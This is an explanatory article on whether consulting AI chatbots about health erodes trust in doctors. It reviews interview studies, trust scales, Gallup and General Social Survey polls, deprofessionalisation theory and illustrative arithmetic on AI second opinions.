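# Does turning to AI erode public trust in doctors and other professionals?

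## What trust in a professional means and how it is measured

People go to doctors, lawyers and other professionals for judgements they cannot make themselves and usually cannot check. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use large language models to answer questions in ordinary language, have made checking easier. Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before, after or instead of an appointment, and some commentators argue that this habit is weakening the authority of expertise. Researchers have studied this claim mostly in medicine.

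*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026), based on interviews with 48 people who had asked AI about their health, describes a patient in China with radiating pain. A chatbot suggested that the pain could be shingles. The doctor saw no rash and also recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient trusted the first doctor less afterwards but kept seeking confirmation and treatment from doctors.

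The patient lost trust in one doctor, but their opinion of doctors in general seems to have survived, since another doctor's word settled the matter. It is unclear whether the patient will ever again accept a diagnosis without checking it, or whether they will book the next appointment. The claim that AI erodes trust could refer to any of these changes, and one can happen without the others.

### Competence, integrity and benevolence

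Medical researchers have borrowed a definition of trust from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. They trace this willingness largely to three beliefs about the other party. A patient who trusts a doctor believes that the doctor knows medicine (competence), is truthful and keeps to principles the patient accepts (integrity), and wants the patient to do well for reasons beyond the fee (benevolence). Trust in a professional is then a willingness to depend on the professional's judgement because of these beliefs.

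Not all researchers divide trust into these three beliefs. Hall, Dugan and colleagues (2001), in *Trust in Physicians and Medical Institutions*, found no commonly shared understanding of the word in medicine, and a later review of six questionnaires, *Measuring trust in one's physician*, sorted their contents into ten dimensions, including confidentiality and fairness. But the three beliefs recur, and a patient can hold one without another. For example, a patient may think a surgeon is superb and still suspect that the surgeon recommended a knee operation mainly for the income.

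A chatbot that offers a different diagnosis mainly affects trust in a doctor's competence, but much distrust of doctors has other causes. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to explain their level of trust and had a language model sort 200 answers from people at the two lowest levels. About 35 percent complained that money came before patients, and 27.5 percent complained of poor care or negligence. A better diagnosis doesn't address the complaint about money, but a chatbot's explanations might. Some of Ding and Wang's interviewees became less suspicious of overprescribing after a chatbot explained why a doctor might order a given test or drug.

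Surveys are poor at separating people's beliefs about doctors' caring, skill and honesty. In *Trust in the Medical Profession*, Hall, Camacho and colleagues (2002) asked 502 American adults to respond to 25 statements about doctors. People who rated doctors poorly on one of these qualities tended to rate them poorly on the others, and a single underlying attitude accounted for nearly all the pattern in the answers. If such a score falls, researchers can tell that opinion of doctors has worsened but not which belief changed.

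### Deference and reliance

Deference is accepting a professional's advice without checking it. Another of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a flare-up of gum disease at night and learned from a chatbot that irrigation might help. The next day, the dentist recommended extraction. The patient, who dreaded extraction, asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. This patient did not defer but still left the treatment to the dentist. Others hid their use of AI altogether, and one explained that the doctor might otherwise mistake it for a lack of trust.

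Mayer and colleagues' model helps explain why people's behavior can change when their trust does not. In the model, people act on trust when it outweighs the risk they perceive, but their behavior also depends on the stakes and the alternatives available. Checking a diagnosis used to require another appointment or an evening of reading. With AI it takes a minute, so a patient who trusts the doctor as much as before may check far more often.

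Checking a doctor's advice has some connection to trust. In the survey by Hall and colleagues (2002), people who had once sought a second opinion averaged 30.6 on a trust scale from 11 to 55, compared with 35.2 for those who had not. The question was about second opinions people sought because they were worried about their care, so some link is unsurprising, but asking a chatbot out of curiosity may be different.

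Reliance is what people do with advice, such as taking tablets or booking or cancelling a visit. It can fall while trust holds steady, as when someone with a mild rash gets an adequate answer at midnight and sees no reason to go in. FOX 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports an estimate from Gallup, the American polling company, that 14 million people had skipped a visit to a doctor because of information from AI. That is a large effect on reliance, but by itself it is not evidence about trust. Conversely, a patient with only one clinic in reach may follow the orders of a doctor they distrust, which Mayer and colleagues would call cooperation without trust.

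A fall in trust can be appropriate, since calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the source is right. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, draw on automation research in which people revise their trust as they watch a system succeed or fail. Clients who cannot verify an expert's work have to rely on the signs they can see, and a visible error is one of the most striking. If the first doctor in the shingles case misjudged the pain, lower trust was a sensible response. But one episode is weak evidence about a doctor, and recommending a further examination when no rash was visible may have been good practice.

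### One's own doctor and doctors in general

Personal trust is trust in one's own doctor, while institutional trust is trust in doctors as a group or in the people who run medicine. Hall and colleagues compared the two by asking the same people matching sets of 11 statements, one about their own doctor and one about doctors in general. The average score was 42.7 for their own doctor and 33.5 for doctors in general, which works out per statement to just short of "agree" and barely above neutral. *Trust in the Healthcare System and Physicians in Croatia* (Nikodem, Ćurković and Borovečki, 2022) found the same order in a random sample of 1,230 people: 78.3 percent had high or very high trust in their family physician, 65.6 percent in physicians and 58.7 percent in the healthcare system.

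Part of the difference arises because people leave doctors they distrust and stay with the ones they like. Hall and colleagues also suggest that patients want to believe in their own doctor because doubting them would be uncomfortable. The two kinds of trust are only weakly related. The correlation between general trust and a separate measure of trust in one's own doctor was 0.31 (1 would be a perfect correlation), so differences in one account for about a tenth of the differences in the other. A patient who often hears that chatbots outdo doctors could think less of the profession and still trust their own doctor.

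Hall and colleagues interviewed only people who had a regular doctor and some means of paying for care. Scores like these leave out people without either, who may have the most reason to turn to a chatbot.

### What the survey questions ask

Polls rarely have room for 11 statements. Gallup asks Americans to rate the "honesty and ethical standards" of people in various occupations, from very high to very low. In December 2024, 15 percent rated medical doctors very high, 38 percent high and 33 percent average. News reports usually add the top two answers, which gives 53 percent. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* reports 57 percent a year later. The question covers integrity but not competence, so a respondent who thinks doctors are honest but often wrong can truthfully answer "very high".

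The General Social Survey, run by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, has included a question about confidence in medicine since 1973 (*conmedic* in the codebook). Interviewers ask how much confidence respondents have in "the people running these institutions", and respondents choose a great deal, only some or hardly any. Respondents decide for themselves whether the people running medicine are doctors, hospital executives or officials.

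Perlis and colleagues asked how much people trusted physicians and hospitals "to do what is right", and reported the share who answered "a lot". Because the question combined physicians with hospitals, it didn't measure trust in the profession alone. Until August 2022, it asked only about doing the right thing in the coronavirus outbreak. To test the change, the researchers gave both versions to 4,001 people and found a correlation of 0.76 between the answers. This suggests that the two versions rank people similarly by trust, but the percentage answering "a lot" could still differ between them.

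A fourth question comes closest to measuring deference. In Gallup's *Most Americans Take Doctor's Advice Without Second Opinion*, respondents say whether they usually feel confident in the accuracy of their doctor's advice or usually find it necessary to check for second opinions or do their own research. In 2010, 70 percent chose confidence. Neither answer fits someone who is confident but checks anyway.

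Scales for a patient's own doctor are more thorough. Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall (2005), in *Development of abbreviated measures to assess patient trust in a physician*, cut the longer questionnaires down to five statements each. Patients rate how far they agree with statements such as that a named doctor is "extremely thorough and careful", or sometimes puts the doctor's own convenience before the patient's medical needs. Scores run from 5 to 25, and the averages were 20.43 for one's own doctor and 14.97 for the profession. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the profession's version sets a demanding standard by including the statement that a doctor "would never mislead you about anything". Their scale for health insurers includes a statement about needing to double-check everything the company does. The scales for doctors have no such statement, so a patient could start checking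 a doctor with a chatbot and keep the same score.

The wording of a question and the choice of answers can change how much confidence people report. Smith (1993), in *A Comparison of Two Confidence Scales*, compared two confidence questions from the 1991 General Social Survey. With three answers to choose from, about 18 percent of respondents expressed a great deal of confidence in Congress. With five, about 25 percent chose one of the top two. "Organized religion" scored 14 points lower than "churches and religious organizations". Medicine was on only one of the two lists, but there is no reason to think wording affects it any less. The difference between the 40 percent that Perlis and colleagues report for January 2024 and Gallup's 53 percent for that December is therefore not evidence that trust in doctors rose during the year.

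Survey results also depend on how respondents are chosen. A probability sample draws people at random from the population, which allows pollsters to calculate a margin of error. An opt-in sample, as in the surveys by Perlis and colleagues, consists of people who volunteered or joined a panel. Weighting by characteristics such as age and education may not remove every difference between them and the public. This is a particular concern in studies of chatbots, because people who answer online surveys for rewards may be unusually comfortable with AI.

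### Three ways AI could affect trust

A patient may consult AI without getting a professional's opinion. The chatbot might make doctors seem less necessary, or it might lead a reluctant patient to see one. Any effect on trust is indirect and depends on what the patient concludes about doctors as a group.

AI may also visibly agree or disagree with a professional by giving an AI second opinion, which is an AI system's assessment of a question on which the professional has also given a view. In the shingles case, the doctor lost some trust because the AI disagreed. Agreement can increase trust. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had stomach pain and feared a virus, and trusted the doctor more after both the chatbot and the doctor attributed the pain to recent meals.

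Finally, the professional may use AI. Patients might see a doctor who consults an AI program as thorough, or as someone who needs help. Zondag, Rozestraten and Grimmelikhuijsen (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, studied such doctors and measured perceived competence, integrity and benevolence separately, because using AI could make a doctor seem both more capable and less attentive.

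A survey that asks only whether people "use AI for health" does not distinguish asking privately about a rash from checking a doctor's diagnosis, and it does not cover the doctor's own use of AI. If trust in a doctor rises when AI agrees with the diagnosis and falls when it disagrees, the two effects could cancel out and leave an average change near zero.

### What each kind of study can show about cause

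Repeated polls ask new samples of people the same question over the years. If the wording and sampling method stay the same, the polls show whether and when trust in a population changed, but not whose opinion changed or why. In surveys by Perlis and colleagues, the share of Americans with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. Chatbots spread during the later part of that period, but so did a great deal of anger about the pandemic. Timing is more useful for ruling out AI as a cause than for showing that it was one, because a decline that came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 needs some other explanation.

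Ding and Wang followed their interviews with a survey of 546 Chinese adults and found that those who rated AI's health explanations more highly also trusted physicians more, with a correlation of 0.49. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it measured everyone once, so it cannot show why the two were related. Good explanations may have strengthened trust, people who already trusted their doctors may have liked a chatbot that agreed with them, or some people may give generous ratings to everything. Smith's comparison lends some support to the last explanation, because people with more confidence in one institution on his lists tended to have more confidence in all the others, including pairs such as business and churches or Congress and schools. Everyone in Ding and Wang's survey had used AI, so it also cannot compare users with non-users.

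A panel study surveys the same people more than once, so it can show what came first. Perlis and colleagues looked at respondents who answered two consecutive surveys and had not had a COVID-19 vaccine by the first. Those with high trust in the first survey had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of being vaccinated by the second, depending on the date. Trust came before the vaccine, but something else, such as a worried spouse, could have encouraged both, and the researchers say their design does not let them examine causation directly. A comparable panel on AI would have to measure trust before and after people started using chatbots, and also follow people who never did. Even then, a bad experience with a doctor might both drive a person to the chatbot and lower their trust.

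Randomised experiments deal with this by assigning people to different conditions by chance. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser, who missed an invalid choice in some versions and caught it in others. Because participants were assigned their adviser at random, the lower trust in advisers who missed the error must have come from that mistake, apart from chance differences between the groups. Many experiments in medicine are vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people different versions of a described situation and ask them to rate it. These can isolate the effect of a single disagreement between doctor and machine, but they can't reproduce a patient's history with a doctor. Kim and colleagues' participants also met their adviser only once, whereas half the people Hall and colleagues interviewed had been with their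 doctor for six years or more.

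## The arguments that AI will discredit professional judgement, and the replies

Sociologists were asking whether computers would weaken doctors' authority almost fifty years before ChatGPT. Their main concern was who could access medical knowledge. More recent arguments are about the mistakes an AI second opinion might reveal and the personal relationships a chatbot might replace. On one philosophical view, some loss of deference would be welcome.

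### Open access to medical knowledge

In the 1960s many American sociologists expected most occupations to turn into professions, because more and more work seemed to require specialised knowledge. In 1973 Marie Haug, a sociologist at Case Western Reserve University, put forward the opposite hypothesis, that professions might lose the features that set them apart from other work. She called this deprofessionalisation. Haug (1988), in *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*, considered three such features in medicine: a monopoly of specialised knowledge, freedom from outside control, and authority over patients.

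Haug reasoned that patients obey doctors largely because doctors know things that patients can't easily find out, so patients have less reason to obey when that knowledge becomes accessible. She thought that popular books, better schooling and experience had already weakened doctors' monopoly on this knowledge. A mother of seven, she wrote, may know more about treating colic than a pediatrician fresh from training. But she considered computers the greatest threat, because knowing how to retrieve knowledge from a machine might one day matter more than having memorized it.

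The economist Daniel Susskind and the legal technologist Richard Susskind make a similar argument about professions in general in *The Future of the Professions* (2018). In their account, society struck a "grand bargain" because nobody can know everything. Professions look after bodies of practical expertise and receive exclusive rights to provide certain services. They think the bargain is failing, since most people can't afford a first-rate professional and the work is often hard for outsiders to follow. If machines can supply the expertise, there is less reason to reserve these services for professionals.

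Professionals usually answer that machines can't exercise judgement. Susskind and Susskind reply that people want judgement because they are uncertain and want help, and that a machine may handle uncertainty better than a person can. Their example is a Stanford system that assesses a photograph of a skin lesion by comparing it with 129,450 earlier cases, more than a dermatologist will see in a lifetime.

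This argument is more about need than trust. Susskind and Susskind report that almost 48 million Americans file their taxes with online software. Presumably few of them stopped using an accountant because they thought accountants were dishonest, so their opinion of accountants may not have changed even though they rely on them less. The argument implies a loss of trust only if people believed in professionals partly because they had no alternative, or if seeing a machine do the work will make them conclude that it was never very difficult.

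The sociologist Eliot Freidson, whom Haug described as the most critical of her idea, thought that access to information would change little. In a 1984 reply quoted in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988), he argued that new knowledge constantly replaces whatever the public has learned, so the gap between doctor and patient remains. He added that doctors decide what goes into the computers and that only they are equipped to interpret what comes out. Given that gap, he wrote, "potentially universal access to stored data is meaningless".

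AI chatbots have weakened this reply. A patient searching a medical database in 1984 would have found much material that was hard to apply to their own case. A chatbot applies the material for them and answers follow-up questions. Doctors also don't decide what goes into the most widely used chatbots, because technology companies build them. Susskind and Susskind anticipated this and considered it a significant threat that the public might escape one set of gatekeepers only to acquire another.

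Freidson's other argument has lasted better. *Medical Personnel*, his encyclopedia entry from the late 1960s, traces much of the profession's strength to a state-supported monopoly. Through licensing, doctors control admission to hospital, prescriptions and laboratory tests. This monopoly doesn't depend on keeping patients ignorant. However much a patient learns about antibiotics from a chatbot, a doctor still has to prescribe them. Paul Starr's history, *The Social Transformation of American Medicine*, seeks to explain how American doctors reached this position. A review in The New York Review of Books describes them as able to control their own numbers and set their own standards of education and performance, with public approval and the support of licensing laws.

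But licensing does not protect all doctors equally. Freidson distinguished practices that depend on patients' choices from those that depend on referrals by other doctors. A neighborhood general practitioner has to satisfy patients by the patients' own standards, while a pathologist has to satisfy colleagues. If chatbots change what patients expect, general practitioners will be affected first. Some may go along with a chatbot's suggestion to avoid losing the patient.

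The history of licensing also suggests that doctors can gain authority without a complete monopoly. Weisz's *Medical Authority* (2019) describes the British reform of 1858, which let anyone practise medicine but created a register of qualified practitioners and protected the title of licensed doctor. Chatbots may be bringing back a similar arrangement for medical advice. According to Weisz, scholars generally agree that doctors' authority over patients grew during the first half of the twentieth century, so competition from unlicensed healers evidently did not prevent it.

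According to a review of *The system of professions*, Andrew Abbott argues that professions compete over problems their expertise can solve, and that a technical change such as the spread of computers can weaken a profession's control over its work. Psychotherapists took over some of the clergy's work through such competition, while lawyers and accountants reached a settlement. Chatbots might likewise take over routine questions about symptoms and leave examination and treatment to doctors. Doctors would then have a smaller role, but patients could trust them just as much in it.

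The licensing argument explains why people keep using doctors, but it is weaker at explaining why they trust them. Even a patient who distrusts every doctor needs one to get a prescription. In the long run, the licence also depends on trust. In Freidson's theory, as Wolinsky explains it, a profession gets its legal independence only after persuading the public that it serves others. If enough people stopped believing that, legislators could take away some of the profession's privileges.

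By 1988, Haug's evidence for her hypothesis was strongest on authority over patients. People who would once have quietly ignored a doctor's orders were openly asking to take part in decisions, especially if they were young or well educated. She concluded that the evidence favored her hypothesis, though not with 95 percent confidence, and suggested checking again in about 2009. Weisz reports a scholarly consensus that authority over patients has declined since the 1960s and 1970s. More recent research describes a transformation instead, and some historians doubt that there was ever a golden age in which patients did as they were told.

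Haug mostly observed a fall in deference, which can happen while trust holds steady, and which began well before most people had a computer. Wolinsky lists five causes that Haug gave for doctors' loss of standing, and only one was computerised information. The others were better education, doctors' growing dependence on specialists and engineers, competition from self-help groups and other health workers, and rising costs, which made doctors look less altruistic. Chatbots have little to do with this last cause. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* (1988) also discusses it, pointing out that American medicine had lost its exemption from antitrust law, as if doctors were no more disinterested than businessmen.

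### Mistakes that patients could not see before

Another argument is that doctors make mistakes patients usually can't detect, and that when an AI second opinion reveals some of them, those patients think less of doctors. *Beyond the Screen* (Traylor, Kern and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chatbot is at fault, warning that misinformation can erode trust in both AI and healthcare providers, particularly when the two give conflicting advice. The article reviews 82 publications, including editorials and opinion pieces, so this is a reasonable worry rather than a measured effect.

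But an AI that exposes wrong advice also confirms correct advice, and some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a doctor answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether or not a lump needs a biopsy, and is right 85 percent of the time. An AI is also right 85 percent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, so that knowing one of them is wrong gives no clue about the other. The figures are only for illustration. Out of 400 patients, the typical result would be:

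| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 289 | 51 |
| Doctor wrong | 51 | 9 |

The doctor and the AI agree in 298 cases, or 74.5 percent. This includes the nine in which both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must have given the same one. The doctor is right in 289 of the cases where they agree, or about 97 percent, and in 51 of the 102 where they disagree, or 50 percent.

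A patient who knew these figures would begin with 85 percent confidence in the doctor's answer. After hearing from the AI, the patient's confidence would rise to 97 percent or fall to 50. Averaged over all 400 patients, it would still be 85 percent, which is also how often the doctor is right. The average would stay the same with other figures too, because people whose expectations are accurate can't predict that the next piece of evidence will lower their confidence on average. If they could, they should have lowered it already.

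So AI second opinions reduce average confidence only if people's earlier beliefs were mistaken or they respond to the second opinions wrongly. They may, for example, have overrated their doctors. Suppose patients think that the doctor is right 95 percent of the time, when the true figure is still 85. They will expect the AI to disagree with the doctor in 18.5 percent of cases, but it will do so in 25.5 percent. If they weigh the evidence sensibly, their average confidence in the doctor's answers will fall from 95 percent to between 93 and 94. It will fall further as they notice how often the disagreements occur. This loss of trust makes their beliefs about the doctor more accurate.

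Overrating the AI is more damaging. Suppose that patients correctly believe the doctor is right 85 percent of the time, but believe the AI is right 99 percent of the time when it is also right 85 percent of the time. When the two disagree, patients' confidence in the doctor falls to about 5 percent, although the doctor is right in half of those cases. Their average confidence across all cases drops from 85 percent to about 76. The quality of the doctor's advice hasn't changed, so this would be erosion in the sense that commentators fear.

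If the AI really is better than the doctor, being right 95 percent of the time, and patients know it, their average confidence in the doctor's answers remains at 85 percent. But when the two disagree, the doctor is right only 23 percent of the time, and a sensible patient will usually side with the AI. Average trust in doctors can therefore hold steady while they lose most disagreements with the AI.

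It also matters whether the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently, and they may not. Traylor and colleagues point out that chatbots learn from medical literature as well as from less reliable sources, so a mistaken belief that is common among doctors could also appear in a chatbot's answers. Patients may also leave out the same symptom when they describe their problem to each. Suppose that the AI repeats half of the doctor's mistakes. The two then agree in 85 percent of cases, but the doctor is right in only 91 percent of those. A patient who thought the mistakes were independent would still be 97 percent confident after an agreement, and average confidence would rise to about 90 percent, so shared mistakes would make people trust doctors too much.

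Most medical questions have more than two possible answers. With five possible diagnoses and wrong answers spread evenly among them, the doctor and the AI rarely make the same mistake by chance. Their agreement is therefore even more reassuring, and when they agree the doctor is right 99 percent of the time. When they disagree, the doctor is right 47 percent of the time, and neither is right about one time in sixteen. Across all cases, the doctor is still right 85 percent of the time.

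Patients also choose when to check, and they probably check the diagnoses they already doubt. If those are hard cases in which the doctor and the AI are each right only 70 percent of the time, the two will disagree in 42 percent of them. A patient who took these hard cases as typical would underestimate the doctor.

All these figures measure confidence in a particular answer. Trust in the doctor who gave it should change much less, so a patient with good reason to question a diagnosis after one disagreement with an AI still has little reason to change doctors. For example, a patient might think their doctor is equally likely to be excellent, meaning right 95 percent of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 75 percent of the time. On average, the patient expects the doctor to be right 85 percent of the time. If an AI that is also right 85 percent of the time disagrees with the doctor once,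 the patient's estimate should fall to about 82 percent. If the AI agrees once, the estimate should rise to about 86 percent.

People may not respond so sensibly. In the original example, a disagreement lowers confidence in the doctor's answer by 35 points and an agreement raises it by 12. These changes balance because agreements are almost three times as common. A patient who remembers each disagreement but dismisses each agreement as expected would end up with less than 85 percent confidence in the doctor, even with an accurate view of both the doctor and the AI. Experiments on disagreement can test whether people do this.

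### A chatbot that is always available

Neither argument has much to do with how doctors behave toward patients, although patients care about this a great deal. *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2026) cites a survey of patients who did not trust their doctor. At least 75 percent gave reasons unrelated to the doctor's medical knowledge or advice. A quarter said the doctor spent too little time with them, 14 percent that the doctor did not know them, and another 14 percent that the doctor did not listen. Three percent mentioned a lack of eye contact.

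Apart from eye contact, a chatbot does well on this list. It is available at any hour and can answer the same question repeatedly. Traylor and colleagues add that people may prefer to ask it about matters they are reluctant to raise with a doctor, such as mental or sexual health. Heumann and Steinhubl argue that chatbots are at least as cheap and easy to reach as the rest of the internet, and much better at making people feel heard.

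The argument for erosion is that trust in a doctor grows through contact. If people take their small questions to a chatbot, they see the doctor less often and have fewer chances to see that the doctor is kind or careful. When they do go, a ten-minute appointment may feel abrupt compared with an hour of the chatbot's patient explanations. Trust could therefore fall even if no one makes a mistake and the chatbot never contradicts the doctor.

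Some evidence suggests that AI can compete on these terms. Heumann and Steinhubl describe a randomised study of Mo, a conversational agent that gives medical advice under doctors' supervision. Patients rated Mo clearer than ordinary contact with a physician and gave it similar marks for empathy and trust. Because doctors supervised Mo, some of that trust may have been in the doctors.

The usual reply is that a doctor offers things that conversation can't. A doctor can feel an abdomen, notice that a patient looks worse than last month, and connect a complaint with a recent bereavement. Traylor and colleagues argue that AI may not fully understand the circumstances of a person's life and lacks the empathy that comes from personal contact. The physical examination seems the strongest of these points, because patients who found Mo as empathetic as a doctor might not notice any lack of empathy.

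Doctors are also accountable for what they do. Freidson describes a study of medical students in Kansas, whose teachers stressed that a doctor who works directly with a patient must take the blame for bad results. If a chatbot gives harmful advice, it is less clear who will take the blame, and Traylor and colleagues considered liability unresolved when they wrote. Accountability matters most when the stakes are high, so a person might accept a chatbot's opinion on a sore throat but still want a named surgeon to be accountable for an operation.

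The distrust may also come before people turn to a chatbot. Heumann and Steinhubl think something like this happened with the internet. They consider it unlikely that online searching directly caused the decline in trust in American healthcare, and they blame high costs and poor access for driving people online.

AI might even save doctors some time. According to figures that Heumann and Steinhubl cite, American physicians spend 27 percent of their office time with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. Software that writes up the notes could let a doctor look at the patient instead of the screen. Employers might use the saved time for longer appointments, or they might schedule more of them.

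### Whether less deference would be a loss

The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the assumption, shared by most people who worry about declining trust, that more trust would be better. In a public talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls having more trust a stupid aim. She would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, and gives the example of people who had plenty of trust and placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She does consider trust important, and in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) approves of Confucius's advice that a ruler should give up weapons and food before giving up trust.

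O'Neill argues that people have to judge whether someone is trustworthy in a specific matter to place trust well. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for the British assessment of university research, quotes her as saying that people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". Someone could reasonably trust a family doctor to treat an infection but not to choose between two cancer drugs. If an AI second opinion helps people draw such distinctions, they may defer less and be better off.

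O'Neill also considers polls very bad guides to how much trust there is. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she pointed out that people tell pollsters they trust no one, doctors included, and then rely on them anyway. But *New cynics will never flourish*, a review of the lectures in Times Higher Education, adds that they do so "perforce". This is a difficulty for her argument, because people who have no choice but to rely on someone may not trust them.

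John Hardwig, another philosopher, is less hopeful about what laypeople can judge for themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that people unavoidably rely on experts whose reasons they can't assess. Hardwig observed that he believed many things he had no evidence for, as Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do it for very many. On this view, it can be rational to accept a cardiologist's reading of a heart trace without understanding it.

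Patients who turn to a chatbot mostly replace this dependence with dependence on the chatbot. A patient who can't read a heart trace and prefers the chatbot's reading to the cardiologist's is still relying on a reading they couldn't do themselves. The chatbot's explanation may help if the patient can follow it well enough to spot a gap or think of a useful question. But Heumann and Steinhubl warn that fluent, coherent text is persuasive even when its claims are false.

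A position between O'Neill's and Hardwig's may be possible. Almassi accepts that people depend on experts but rejects the idea that they have no evidence for what they believe on an expert's word. A patient can't check the diagnosis but may know that the doctor has been right before, or that a second doctor came to the same conclusion. An AI's agreement could be evidence of this sort. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI is right and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the doctor, and a patient is unlikely to know either.

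Deference may also have benefits. Haug cites the historian Edward Shorter, who complained that patients who no longer believe in their doctors lose the placebo effect, the improvement that comes from expecting to get better. Others feared that patients who took part in decisions would press for technological solutions when the diagnosis was uncertain. But she also cites a popular book by the surgeon Bernie Siegel, who held that taking part speeds healing.

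O'Neill's standard is close to calibrated trust, and a general rise in suspicion would not meet it. People who question everything their doctors tell them will catch some mistakes but also reject much sound advice.

### What the arguments predict

Researchers can test these arguments against the following predictions.

1. If open access to knowledge undermines trust, trust should have fallen faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than before it, and faster among chatbot users than among otherwise similar people who don't use them. The spread of internet searching should have had an effect of the same kind.

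2. If Freidson was right about licensing, patients will question doctors more but keep going to them for prescriptions, tests and operations. Any fall in visits should be mainly among people who only wanted an answer.

3. If people respond sensibly to AI second opinions, agreement should raise their confidence in a doctor's answer and disagreement should lower it. Where doctor and AI agree three-quarters of the time, the drop should be about three times the size of the rise. A larger drop would mean that average confidence falls. An experiment that includes only disagreements can't settle this.

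4. If people overrate AI, they will side with it in disagreements more often than its record justifies, and doctors who were right will lose trust along with those who were wrong.

5. If chatbots replace the relationship with a doctor, people who swap appointments for chatbots should gradually lose trust in their own doctor, while people who use both should not. If bad experiences with doctors are what send people to chatbots, the low trust should come first.

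6. If less deference is an improvement, people with access to AI should get better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. If they simply accept less of both, it is not.

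## Sixty years of polls on trust in doctors and other experts

Pollsters have asked Americans about medicine since the 1960s, so their polls can show whether trust fell faster after ChatGPT's release. Confidence in the people who run medicine has more than halved since the 1960s, mostly before ChatGPT's release. Opinion of doctors themselves held up much better until the pandemic.

### Confidence in the people who run medicine

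The oldest figures come from the Harris Poll, an American opinion survey. *Trust in Medicine, the Health System & Public Health* (Blendon and Benson, 2022) reports that 73 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the people in charge of running medicine in 1966. The share fell to 57 percent by 1973 and 34 percent by 2012. So 16 points of the 39-point drop came in the first seven years, when few Americans had ever used a computer.

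The General Social Survey began asking almost the same question in 1973. Its figure for medicine peaked at 61 percent in 1976. By 2022 it was 33 percent, which Heumann and Steinhubl say was about 13 points lower than in 1990. That puts the 1990 figure at about 46 percent, so confidence fell about 15 points from 1976 to 1990 and about 13 points from 1990 to 2022. ChatGPT can't explain this decline because it wasn't released until November 30, 2022.

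Confidence in other institutions fell too. *Long term, short term* (2025), a blog post that compares the survey's 1967 and 2024 rounds, reports that average confidence was lower in 2024 for every institution on the list except organized labor. Blendon and Benson report that 77 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time in the mid-1960s, and only 25 percent did in 1980. Confidence in banks fell from 60 percent in 1979 to 33 percent in 2021. Patients' growing access to medical knowledge may have contributed to the decline in confidence in medicine, but it can't explain the equally large decline for banks.

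Blendon and Benson do think cost was a problem specific to medicine. They argue that people judge an institution by how it handles the issues that matter most to them, and for years Americans' main concern about healthcare has been its price. In 2019, nearly three-quarters of the public said high hospital prices were a major cause of high healthcare costs, and about two-thirds said the same of what doctors and other health professionals charged. Harvard School of Public Health's *Americans mistrust medical profession but like their own doctors*, a summary of an earlier study led by Blendon, notes that adults on low incomes were significantly less trusting of doctors.

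Poor treatment seems a less likely cause. In a survey of 29 countries, the United States tied for 24th in trust in the medical profession but ranked third in patients' satisfaction with their last visit to a doctor.

### How Americans rate doctors' honesty

Gallup's ratings of doctors' honesty and ethical standards followed a different course. In Gallup's *December Wave*, the results sheet for 2024, the share of Americans who rated doctors high or very high stayed between 64 and 70 percent from 2008 to 2019, even though confidence in medicine's leaders was low and searching for symptoms online had become routine. According to Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low*, doctors' 53 percent rating in 2024 was their lowest since the mid-1990s, so their ratings had recovered from a similar low once before.

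Gallup also asks every June how much confidence people have in "the medical system", and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "quite a lot". Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) reports the results since 1998. Because the question is about the whole system, respondents may have insurers and hospital bills in mind as much as doctors. The table shows these results beside the honesty ratings of doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Gallup asks about honesty in December, and the latest ratings are from 2025.

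| | Doctors' honesty (December) | Nurses' honesty (December) | Pharmacists' honesty (December) | Confidence in the medical system (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 65% | 85% | 64% | 36% |
| 2020 | 77% | 89% | 71% | 51% |
| 2021 | 67% | 81% | 63% | 44% |
| 2022 | 62% | 79% | 58% | 38% |
| 2023 | 56% | 78% | 55% | 34% |
| 2024 | 53% | 76% | 57% | 36% |
| 2025 | 57% | 75% | 53% | 32% |
| 2026 | | | | 28% |

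All four measures jumped in 2020 and then fell. Doctors' rating rose and fell the most of the three professions, dropping 24 points in four years. It was also the only one of the three to rise in 2025.

### The pandemic and the decline that followed

Doctors' rating jumped in 2020 because the public was grateful to doctors and nurses, who were working at some risk to themselves in hospitals full of COVID-19 patients. Some of the later fall was this gratitude wearing off. By December 2021 doctors were back to 67 percent, close to where they had been for a decade. But the rating kept falling after that, so something else must have lowered it too.

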